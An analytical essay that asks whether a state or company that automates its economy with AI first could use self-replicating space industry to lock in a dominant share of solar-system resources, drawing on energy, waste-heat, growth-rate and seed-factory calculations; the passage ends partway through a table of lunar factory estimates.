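# Early space industrialization as a way for the first AI-automated economy to escape Earth's resource limits

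## The proposed route and the physical quantities behind it

Space industrialization means building power plants, mines and factories beyond Earth and running them on the sunlight and materials found there. So far, governments and companies have put satellites, probes and a few crewed stations into space, nearly all built on Earth. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that this could change quickly once machines can do most human work, and that whoever industrializes space first might gain a lasting economic advantage.

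Suppose one state, bloc or company (the Leader) automates most work before all others (its rivals). Its factories build robots and more factories, and its output climbs until it runs short of energy, land, minerals, or Earth's capacity to shed heat. The Leader then sends machines to the Moon or into orbit, where they make more machines out of local material. It keeps growing, while its rivals, still confined to Earth, do not. This would be a resource grab, which means taking control of unowned resources (here, sunlight and material beyond Earth) before others do.

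The route needs four claims to be true. Space industry has to be possible early, while the Leader is still ahead. It has to grow fast, because rivals would have decades to follow if it took thirty years to double. The Leader has to be able to keep the resources it claims, despite competitors and legal challenges. And those resources have to raise the Leader's share of the world economy, not only its absolute wealth. A Leader with 60 per cent of world output that obtains 60 per cent of the resources in space becomes enormously richer but keeps the same share (proportional division). For its share to rise, a modest lead must yield a far larger portion of the new resources (a winner-takes-all dynamic). Any of the four claims can fail while the others hold. For example, building factories on the Moon quickly would do little for the Leader's share if rivals landed their own six months later.

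### Why automation could shorten doubling times

The supply of workers limits growth in today's economy. A firm can buy a second factory, but it also needs a second workforce, and populations grow slowly. If AI does the design, planning and research, and AI-directed robots do the manual work, investment can increase the supply of labour as well as machines. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call the result an industrial explosion. They expect growth to be gradual at first, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots, and faster later.

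The useful measure is the doubling time, which is how long an industry needs to make as much equipment as it already has. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online essays, starts from the idea that once labour is automated, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, make it possible to estimate that speed. For example, a steel mill needs machinery, and making the machinery takes steel and electricity. The tables include all of these links. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses this method and finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

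That estimate is for industry on Earth, where suppliers are nearby and air cools the machines, so it can't be applied to the Moon without adjustment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists expect far less from AI even on Earth, at most a few percentage points of growth.

### The energy budget

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. To find Earth's portion, divide the area of Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

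πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With a radius R of 6,370 km and a distance d of 150 million km, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Earth therefore intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fraction as two-billionths, about four times too high, though nothing in their argument hangs on it.)

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 8,600 times as much power, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times as much.

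These ratios are upper limits on physical activity, not forecasts of wealth. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew fourteenfold. Output can grow faster than energy use, and a billion times more energy would not necessarily produce a billion times more of anything people value.

### What Earth limits in practice

Long before an economy used all the sunlight on Earth, it would have a problem with heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance:

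ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here Q is waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects (0.3), and T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin). Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases, so waste heat adds little warming yet. The formula gives about 1 °C of warming at 100 times present energy use and about 11 °C at 1,000 times. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of 6 °C is enough to collapse global biodiversity, and other work in which a rise of about 12 °C makes large regions too hot for people to endure. Their formula leaves out climate feedbacks, so it probably underestimates the warming.

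How soon this matters depends almost entirely on the growth rate. If energy use grows exponentially at a rate r, it reaches M times its present level after ln(M)/r years. The table applies this formula to three growth rates: the average for world energy use since 1964, the recent growth of AI's electricity use (both from Nachtrieb and Smith), and the yearly doubling that AI Frontiers estimates for physical output.

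| Energy use compared with today | 2.1% a year | 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 215 years | 31 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 323 years | 46 years | 10 years |
| 8,600 times (all sunlight reaching Earth) | 423 years | 60 years | 13 years |
| 19 trillion times (the Sun's whole output) | 1,430 years | 204 years | 44 years |

At the historical growth rate, nobody would need to leave Earth this century or next to escape waste heat. This motive for leaving early depends on the assumption that growth will be very fast.

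The heat limit is also somewhat flexible. Fusion and fossil fuels add all their heat to the planet, but sunlight arrives anyway, so a solar panel adds heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam show that, in the ideal case, this added heat equals 30 per cent of the energy used. Real panels add more because they waste much of the light they absorb. Raising Earth's reflectivity from 0.30 to 0.31 would also help. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it would remove 3.4 watts per square metre, most of the heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use.

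So there is a lot of room left on Earth. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that capturing 5 to 10 per cent of Earth's sunlight would provide a million watts per person. That is enough to run 50,000 computers for each person, each as powerful and efficient as a human brain. Even with ideal panels, the balance above implies 1.5 to 3 °C of warming at that level, which fits Shulman's remark that it is close to what Earth can sustain.

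Land and mineral limits are harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar collectors on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times present energy use, and they point out that industry has used only a small fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon. An interview on Forethought's podcast also presents scarce raw materials as no hard barrier. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) argues instead that industry is limited by how fast diffuse sunlight can power the purification of materials scattered through use, rather than by the size of the stocks. Both views can be right, because an economy with plenty of energy can mine poorer ores and recycle more dilute waste, but each tonne then takes more energy. On Earth that energy turns into heat, so part of the mineral problem becomes a heat problem.

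### Leaving Earth, and where to go

In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1975) described people on Earth's surface as living at the bottom of a gravitational well 4,000 miles deep. Climbing out takes only about 63 megajoules per kilogram, or 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars as electricity. Rockets make it expensive because they have to carry their propellant. The ratio of a rocket's mass at lift-off to its mass in orbit is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change of speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to drag and gravity. With exhaust at 3.5 km/s the ratio is about 15, so propellant makes up 93 per cent of the vehicle's mass on the pad, leaving 7 per cent for the tanks, engines and payload.

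Low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, is the easiest place to reach and is close enough for fast data links, but it has no raw material. Air and weather don't dim the sunlight there, though most satellites pass through Earth's shadow on each orbit.

The Moon has plenty of useful elements. The Apollo 11 soil sample in O'Neill's testimony was 40 per cent oxygen, 19 per cent silicon, 14 per cent iron and 6 per cent aluminium. This soil is regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the Moon and many asteroids. Lifting material off the Moon takes a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it off Earth, and because the Moon has no air, an electric track could launch it into space without a rocket. The drawbacks are nights that last two weeks and a shortage of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. O'Neill expected to find those three elements in carbonaceous asteroids. Some asteroids pass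 near Earth and have almost no gravity, but trips to them take months or years.

Mercury is much harder to reach, because a spacecraft must lose a lot of orbital speed to fall that far towards the Sun. But it has metal-rich rock and sunlight averaging nearly seven times the strength of Earth's. Finally, solar orbit has almost all the energy. A Dyson swarm, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much or all of its light.

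A swarm like that would take a very large amount of material. In "The Colonization of Space", published in *Physics Today*, O'Neill (1974) estimated the volume of the asteroid belt at 4 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. That material would make a film between one and two thousandths of a millimetre thick if spread over a complete sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. Mercury, spread over the smaller sphere at its own distance, would make a layer about 1.4 millimetres thick. The choice of location therefore matters a good deal for the largest versions of the route.

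### Industry that copies itself

No one could launch equipment on this scale from Earth, so every version of the route relies on self-replicating industry, meaning machines that together can make copies of themselves from local material and energy. The industry would grow from a seed, the equipment first sent from Earth. How far it could grow depends on closure, the fraction by mass of its own parts that it can make locally. At 90 per cent closure, each imported tonne supports ten tonnes of new industry, and at 98 per cent it supports fifty. Below 100 per cent, imports still have to double whenever the industry does, so growth in space stays tied to launches from Earth.

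The first colony in O'Neill's 1974 design would have housed 10,000 people and weighed 500,000 tonnes, with 98 per cent of that mass coming from the Moon. That percentage can mislead, because the 10,000 tonnes from Earth included the generator, machine tools and specially made hardware, which are the hardest parts to make. The lunar share was mostly soil, rock, construction material and water. Much of it was there to keep people alive, and a workforce of robots could do without it. AI would therefore change O'Neill's plan by supplying the labour and removing most of the habitat.

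### From O'Neill to Davidson

O'Neill wanted to move nearly all industry off Earth within a century, partly to avoid overloading the planet's heat balance. He thought the first colony could be ready by 1988 for about the cost of the Apollo programme, and that the number of colonies could later double every six years. None of this happened. By April 1975, NASA's estimates for the first colony were three to five times the cost of Apollo, and the Space Shuttle, whose engines he was counting on, always carried freight at far higher prices than he had assumed.

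*A Survey of SPS* (1976), a review of proposals for satellite power, records that O'Neill's emphasis also shifted from overpopulation to energy. In the 1975 testimony, each colony could build a copy of itself in two years, and the colonists would support themselves by building solar power stations that sent energy to Earth as microwaves. The engineer Peter Glaser made the case for such stations in *Solar power from satellites* (1977). O'Neill saw that they could shift economic power between nations. He quoted a young economist's boast, "We can put the Middle East out of business!", and said he would far prefer a multinational programme that included the oil exporters.

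An economy that sells space power to Earth still runs into the heat limit. Collecting the energy in orbit saves land and avoids the night, but Balbi and Lingam point out that once the energy reaches Earth, it warms the planet like any other new source. Supplying 100 times present human use would cause about 1 °C of warming, yet take only one part in 190 billion of the Sun's output. Anything much larger has to be used in space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving data centres there, where radiators can release the heat directly. Computing suits this well because its results can be sent to Earth as a signal. Metal and machinery could be sent down too, but most of an economy on this scale would have to serve customers off Earth or consist of machines building more machines.

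*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), an essay Tom Davidson calls speculative, is about who would end up controlling space resources and whether that control could make a temporary lead permanent. Its argument does not depend on selling anything to Earth. The leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Rivals could keep everything they now own and still end up with a tiny share of the total. Davidson leaves open whether seizing space resources is winner-takes-all, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from seizing them.

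## Economic theory: when space resources would raise a leader's share

In his Forethought essay, Davidson calls his case for space the Grabbing New Resources Argument. He estimates that harnessing all of the Sun's energy could multiply output by about a billion, as long as raw materials didn't run short first. Nobody owns that energy, and a country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power could use that lead to take everything in the solar system, which would give it more than 99.9 per cent of all resources. It could then plausibly go on to control resources beyond the solar system.

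The main difficulty is whether a country could seize more than 99 per cent of the solar system's energy without already producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Davidson notes that the energy might instead be divided proportionally, especially if other countries realise that letting one country take everything would put them at its mercy. But that country might credibly promise never to infringe on anyone's sovereignty, which would give the others less reason to resist. Being first might also be an advantage. He thinks a winner-takes-all dynamic is plausible but doesn't try to settle the matter.

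### What proportional division would still do

Davidson thinks a grab for space resources could matter a great deal even if each country's share only matches its share of world output. He gives the example of a country that produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once that country reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing while the others catch up. But if it takes 90 per cent of the solar system while it is still ahead, the others will have only a tenth of the sunlight even after they copy its machines.

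Suppose output equals resources multiplied by productivity, and the Leader holds 20 per cent of Earth's resources but produces 90 per cent of its output. The Leader makes nine times as much as its rivals from a quarter of their resources, so it must be 36 times as productive. Once its rivals copy its methods, productivity is equal everywhere and the Leader's share of output falls to 20 per cent. If it had first taken 90 per cent of the resources in space, which far exceed those on Earth, its share would have stayed close to 90 per cent.

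Proportional division therefore freezes the Leader's share at its level when the resources were divided. That helps a Leader whose share is at its peak, but a Leader that has only reached 40 per cent would lock in a minority position. The result also lasts only as long as nobody sells, seizes or redistributes the resources.

### Forty-four doublings

World energy use would have to double about 13 times (a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192) to match all the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 31 more times (a further factor of 2³¹, or 2.1 billion) to match the Sun's whole output. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the first limit in about 13 years and the second in about 44. If it doubled every month, it would reach them in about 13 and 44 months. This is why Nachtrieb and Smith call even the Sun's full luminosity "decidedly finite" under constant growth.

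About 70 per cent of these doublings would have to happen away from Earth. An industry that doubles until it has taken all of a resource takes half of it in its last doubling and 99.9 per cent in its last ten. So if two industries are racing for the same resource, their shares depend on how large each one is near the end. Landing first helps the Leader only if it makes the Leader's industry larger at that point.

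### Turning a head start into a share

Suppose the Leader and a rival each send a seed of size S, and each seed doubles every d years. The rival's seed starts work L years after the Leader's. At any later time t, measured from the Leader's start, the two industries have these sizes:

Leader: S × 2^(t/d)

Rival: S × 2^((t − L)/d)

Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 2^(L/d), so the Leader's share of the total is

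1 / (1 + 2^(−L/d))

Because the time t has dropped out, a head start makes the Leader larger by a constant multiple that depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead. If the doubling time d is one year, a one-year lead makes the Leader twice as large and gives it a 67 per cent share. If d is one month, the same lead contains 12 doublings, so the Leader is 4,096 times as large and its share is 99.98 per cent. AI Frontiers applies the same arithmetic to arms production on Earth, where a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

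When the seeds are unequal, the ratio of their sizes multiplies the result, which puts both of Davidson's cases on one scale. If everyone starts at the same moment with seeds in proportion to their output, a 60:40 division stays 60:40, which is proportional division. A one-year lead raises the larger party's share to 75 per cent with yearly doubling, or 99.98 per cent with monthly doubling. Ordinary exponential growth produces a winner-takes-all dynamic whenever the lead lasts for several doublings, without anything special about space. From equal seeds, the Leader needs a lead of 3.2 doublings to get 90 per cent and 6.6 doublings to get 99 per cent.

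### How fast industry might double

The answer now depends heavily on the doubling time, and published estimates vary widely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote both the AI Frontiers article and the essays in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His figure of about a year is in the middle of a range. With plants running around the clock and his central costs for robots and computing, he gets a doubling time of about ten and a half months. When he doubles the capital cost of mines and oil wells and adds delays for equipment delivery and construction, the doubling time rises to 1.2 years. If the owners also consume part of the output, as a standard model of saving implies, it rises to 2.2 years. In a separate calculation, switching to solar panels and batteries at the costs projected for 2030 gives about 18 months.

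All of these figures assume today's production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes that assumption by allowing cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and, for each commodity, the cheapest production method that US industry has used since 1947. Binder's central estimate then falls to four to eight months. In the Forethought essay, Davidson also expects roughly a year just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do. He thinks machinery could double in weeks at the limits of technology. He and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in a Forethought podcast episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which describes three phases of industrial growth: human workers directed by AI, then machines that copy themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. The shortest doubling times come in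 the last phase, which requires technology that nobody has built.

Growth may be slower than Binder calculates, at least at first. His yearly doubling applies to an economy already reorganized around making machines, while today's economy mostly makes other things. In his simulation of the changeover for AI Frontiers, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because chip production could be hard to double every year with current technology. A broader criticism, in a comment posted with Forethought's interview of Binder, is that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

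Many economists expect much slower growth. The best-known estimate comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put AI's contribution to US output at about 1 per cent over a decade. Binder objects in AI Frontiers that this estimate essentially assumes that AI stays at its 2023 abilities. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he argues that to forecast slow growth is to forecast that full automation won't happen, and he concedes that this may be right. The dispute is therefore mostly about technology. If the sceptics are right that full automation won't happen, economies will still take decades to double, and a head start of a year or two will bring almost no advantage.

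The table shows how much depends on this. The 30-year row is close to the historical pace and roughly matches the pace in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, which projects a tenfold rise in world energy use each century. The 12-year row corresponds to growth of 6 per cent a year, which would be very fast for a rich country.

| Doubling time | 13 doublings (sunlight reaching Earth) | 31 more (the Sun's whole output) | Leader's share from a one-year lead, equal seeds |
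|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 390 years | 930 years | 50.6% |
| 12 years | 156 years | 372 years | 51.4% |
| 2.2 years | 29 years | 68 years | 58% |
| 1 year | 13 years | 31 years | 67% |
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 15.5 years | 80% |
| 1 month | 13 months | 31 months | 99.98% |
| 1 week | 3 months | 7 months | over 99.99% |

On Binder's figures, a one-year lead gives the Leader between 58 per cent and a little under 90 per cent of the solar system. That is a real gain, but it leaves rivals with a substantial part. Near-total control requires either a lead of several years or machines that double every month or two. These estimates are for industry on Earth, and if machines on the Moon or an asteroid copy themselves more slowly, the same lead would give the Leader a smaller share.

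In the Forethought essay, Davidson calculates how fast a single company's physical capital would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's. He imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before its competitors match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson would bet against machinery doubling that quickly immediately after AGI. He later added that overtaking the rest of the world looked more plausible to him, since the company's AI might improve a great deal further before the industrial race began.

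### What would break the result

A rival that starts late can catch up by sending a larger seed. If its seed is k times as large as the Leader's, the ratio falls to 2^(L/d)/k, and the two industries are equal in size when k equals 2^(L/d). If industry doubles every year, a rival one year behind needs a seed twice as large, which a big economy could probably send. If it doubles every month, the rival needs a seed 4,096 times as large, which it can't send unless its economy on Earth has been growing just as fast.

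Travel time matters because growth starts when the machines begin to copy themselves, whatever the launch date. Suppose the Leader launches towards an asteroid 18 months away, and a year later its rival launches to the Moon, a few days away. The rival's factory starts work almost six months before the Leader's. If both go to the same place at the same speed, travel time doesn't affect the gap between them.

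The formula also needs growth to remain exponential. If both industries depend on electronics that arrive from Earth at a fixed rate, each might add the same amount of equipment every year, say one unit. Ten years after the Leader starts, it has ten units and a rival that started a year later has nine, so the Leader's share is 53 per cent and falling. If crowding slows both industries by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays the same and the Leader keeps its advantage. But if crowding slows the larger industry more, perhaps because that industry has to haul material over longer distances, the rival catches up.

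Differences in growth rates can matter more than a head start because they compound. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the second's production after two years. Even if the country that reinvests everything started a year late, it would catch up a year after starting. Over longer periods, much smaller differences are enough. A rival whose machines double every ten months will pass a Leader whose machines double every twelve, despite a one-year handicap, in the sixth year. Twenty years after that, it will be 16 times as large.

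The first country to automate its work may not expand fastest afterwards. Forethought's podcast considers whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in industrialising, and so could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If that happened in space, a winner-takes-all dynamic would favour the leader's rival.

Finally, the parties might agree on how to share space resources. If an enforceable rule reserves 40 per cent of them for everyone except the Leader, the Leader can't get more than 60 per cent, however early it lands. Foreign ownership can have a similar effect without a treaty. If foreigners hold 40 per cent of the shares in the company that builds the factories, they are entitled to 40 per cent of its profits.

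### Whether a leader would go early

So far, the Leader has simply gone to space as soon as it could. But it would also have good uses for its machines at home. Suppose industry doubles every d_E years on Earth and every d_S years in space, and that getting one unit of working equipment into space uses up c units of capital on Earth. After T years, a unit of capital kept on Earth has become 2^(T/d_E) units. The same capital sent to space has become 2^(T/d_S)/c. Space comes out ahead when

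T × (1/d_S − 1/d_E) > log₂ c

If industry in space doubles no faster than industry on Earth, the space investment never overtakes capital kept on Earth, because the left side is zero or negative. With a cost factor of 1,000 and a doubling time in space of two years, capital sent to space falls further behind each year while industry on Earth doubles every year. Even if growth on Earth stops, the space investment takes 20 years to overtake capital left idle on Earth.

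A Leader interested only in output would therefore stay on Earth until growth there had slowed considerably. If electricity generation doubled in four years, then in two, as in Binder's simulation, and every year after that, it would reach 100 times its present level in about 11 years and 1,000 times in about 14. If total energy use grew by the same factor, waste heat would warm the planet by about 1 °C at 100 times the present level and 11 °C at 1,000 times. The pressure to leave would build up in the roughly three years between those two levels. "Early" in this sense means a decade or more after the industrial build-out begins, even with very rapid growth.

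The United States covers about 2 per cent of Earth's surface, so a Leader confined to a territory of that size would reach the limit of its own sunlight five or six doublings before the world did. It could then rent deserts abroad or build on the oceans instead of turning to space. Davidson's Forethought essay lists the high seas among the unclaimed resources that a country might seize.

Another reason to leave early is to establish a claim before anyone else. A seed that costs 1 per cent of the Leader's capital would set back growth on Earth by only about five days if the economy doubles every year, so the Leader could treat it as insurance even if it took decades to pay for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse share the underlying concern that capturing offworld resources is one way a temporary advantage in AI could become a lasting one. How much capital this takes depends on how small a seed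 can be and still grow, which is an engineering question, and a small outlay would also be within rivals' reach.

### Whether growth on Earth would settle the contest first

Davidson himself doubts that space adds much. There is room for so many doublings on Earth, he suspects, that one country could become dominant without leaving it. The reasoning comes from the other half of his Forethought essay, which he calls the Superexponential Growth Argument. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. But if AI allows output to buy more workers and more research, the growth rate itself may rise as the economy expands. Davidson illustrates this with

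Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. Output on this path heads towards infinity at time 1/(kY₀), and the larger economy gets there sooner. If the Leader starts at 60 and its rival at 40, the rival has only tripled, to 120, by the time the formula sends the Leader's output to infinity. No real economy could follow the curve that far, but the Leader wouldn't need to follow it far to have nearly all of the world's output.

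The head-start formula leads to the same conclusion. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both then follow the same accelerating path, still 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the larger economy will be seven doublings ahead. It will produce 128 times as much as its rival, or over 99 per cent of their combined output. The claim in Forethought's podcast that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage fits the same logic, because output has historically taken about 30 years to double.

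A leading country faces two obstacles to outgrowing the rest of the world. The first is trade. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the other three quarters if they trade with one another, so it first needs to pass 50 per cent. Davidson finds this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from 25 to about 72 per cent. Davidson considers the second obstacle, copying, more serious. American AI companies would earn a lot by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build advanced robots in Germany. To stop that, the US government would have to block sales that make the US richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its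 technology to itself.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examines the same question with a formal model. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they own, with other capital included in some versions. The gaps shrink as the follower copies and invests. They grow if using AI makes it better, or if extra income buys more hardware. In the simplest version, without AI that speeds up its own improvement, the leader pulls away when

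βρ > λ_x λ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change if left alone. Both are negative in this case, so the gaps would close, and their product is positive. In one of the report's examples, both rates are −0.2, giving a product of 0.04, while β and ρ are both 0.9, giving 0.81. Because 0.81 is far larger than 0.04, the lead compounds even though copying is fast.

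Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The economies converged in roughly a fifth of them. Between 39 and 62 per cent produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start hardly changed how often the economies diverged, but it made the divergence more extreme. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the proportion of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent, while the proportion that converged stayed near 20 per cent.

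These percentages depend on the assumptions fed into the model, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameters evenly from wide ranges, partly because nobody knows their true values. The range for the quality gap's own growth rate runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five draws out of eight the leader's AI advantage compounds from the start. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The model does show that lasting dominance follows from a broad set of assumptions.

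Sytsma's model contains no land, sunlight or minerals, on Earth or elsewhere, so it doesn't test a resource grab directly, but its outcomes imply different roles for space. Where the gap reaches a hundredfold, the Leader already has 99 per cent of the two economies' income, and dividing the solar system in proportion to income would give it 99 per cent of that too. Space would then make permanent a dominance that the Leader had already gained on Earth. Where the economies converge, the Leader's advantage is temporary, and space could add the most to it, provided the Leader goes there before the gap closes. In many other runs the gap grows slowly, with the Leader's income averaging only 1.3 times the Follower's after 20 years, and a head start in space could decide the outcome.

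Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own, using measures such as restrictions on advanced chips and data-centre expansion. At medium strength, these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of the cases with it. With self-improving AI, a follower would therefore have strong reasons to look for another way to compete.

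Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, argues that a weaker party could overtake the strongest economy by investing in space sooner, or on a much larger scale, while the Leader keeps building on Earth. A simple calculation seems at first to support this. Suppose a rival with a tenth of the Leader's output spends 5 per cent of it on a seed, while the Leader spends 0.1 per cent. If both get the same amount of equipment for their money, the rival's seed is five times as large, and the rival has 83 per cent of the industry in space.

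The Leader can respond, though, at a cost that depends on whether its economy on Earth has kept growing. The rival's seed cost the equivalent of 0.5 per cent of the Leader's output. If industry doubles every year both on Earth and in space, matching the rival will still take 0.5 per cent of the Leader's output however long the Leader waits. If the Leader's economy has stopped growing, the cost rises to 2 per cent of its output after two years, 16 per cent after five and 128 per cent after eight. Stone's weaker party therefore has its best chance against a Leader that has already run out of room to grow on Earth and is slow to react.

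## Engineering models of self-replicating industry in space

A lead on Earth can become a lead in space only if a seed factory small enough to launch can copy itself quickly. Nobody has built one, so the figures come from paper designs. These range from a few tonnes of machinery near a lunar pole to a plan to dismantle Mercury. Their results depend heavily on a few assumed numbers.

### NASA's hundred-tonne factory

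In 1979, a NASA working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while 100 tonnes of machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20. The next year, NASA held a ten-week summer study on automation. The organisers meant to avoid the controversial idea of full self-replication, but the agency's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted on including it. Four participants then split off to design a self-replicating factory.

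NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A 100-tonne seed lands there, and its robots spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to a chemical plant, which uses acid to separate the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, and assembly robots build them into more machines. A canopy of solar cells over the disc supplies about 1.7 megawatts. The factory makes its own solar cells, so its power supply grows with it and it can process more soil each year.

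The seed makes 100 tonnes of equipment in a working year. In NASA's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the canopy works only by day. Twenty calendar years after landing, there would be 512 factories.

The team assumed the replication time, though. It chose 100 tonnes and one year as reasonable trial values, then estimated the mass and power of a factory that could meet them. The estimates range from 63 to 146 tonnes and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because of uncertainty about the chemical plant. The mass totals exclude three tonnes for making electronics, which the table lists in brackets. NASA calls the design a proof of principle and says that the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" remains unknown. Freitas and Merkle report that the agency's next leadership chose not to fund the plan.

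Covering the whole Moon would take about three billion seeds. A single seed would reach that number in 31 to 32 doublings, or about 63 years at NASA's pace. Even then, the factory would receive only about 7 per cent as much sunlight as Earth does, so an economy that needed much more than Earth's sunlight would have to expand beyond the Moon.

### Starting with cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) starts with much less equipment, a first set weighing 7.7 tonnes. It has excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. It draws 64 kilowatts. Near a lunar pole, solar panels that follow the Sun might keep it running 70 per cent of the time. Each hour, the equipment takes in 20 kilograms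 of soil and makes 4 kilograms of parts.

This set can't copy itself. It makes a second generation out of poor mixed alloys, which has to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough, and Earth still supplies the electronics. The machines then improve over several generations, about two years apart:

| Generation | Mass compared with the original design | Electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
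| Second | 2.5 times | none at first, then a few crude components |
| Third | 1.5 times | 90% |
| Fourth | the same | 95% |
| Fifth | the same | 99% |
| Sixth | the same | 100% |

Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with machines from the 1700s and working back up to the 2000s. Chips come late because making them requires dust-free buildings, and the third generation has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment before the fourth can put up those buildings. Meanwhile, control passes from people on Earth to the robots, until the sixth generation is almost fully autonomous.

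The industry needs more mass launched from Earth if it grows faster before it can make its own electronics. If the machines run at half speed, their total mass stays near 100 tonnes for years, and the industry needs only 12 tonnes from Earth. It ends the roughly 20-year build-up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At full speed, it needs 41 tonnes from Earth but ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

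The printers are the weak point. Metzger and colleagues assume that each makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speed, a generation could take ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 per cent of the time takes about six months to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues give three months, which seems to be a slip. They expect to get around the slow printing by printing moulds and casting most parts in metal.

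In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculates the first set's output under weaker assumptions. The last column below divides the set's mass by that output.

| Assumption | Parts per year | Time to make its own mass |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 24.5 tonnes | 3.8 months |
| Printers make 0.1 kg an hour | 4.9 tonnes | 19 months |
| Sunlight 40% of the time | 14.0 tonnes | 6.6 months |
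| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 tonnes | 4.7 months |
| All three together | 2.2 tonnes | 41 months |

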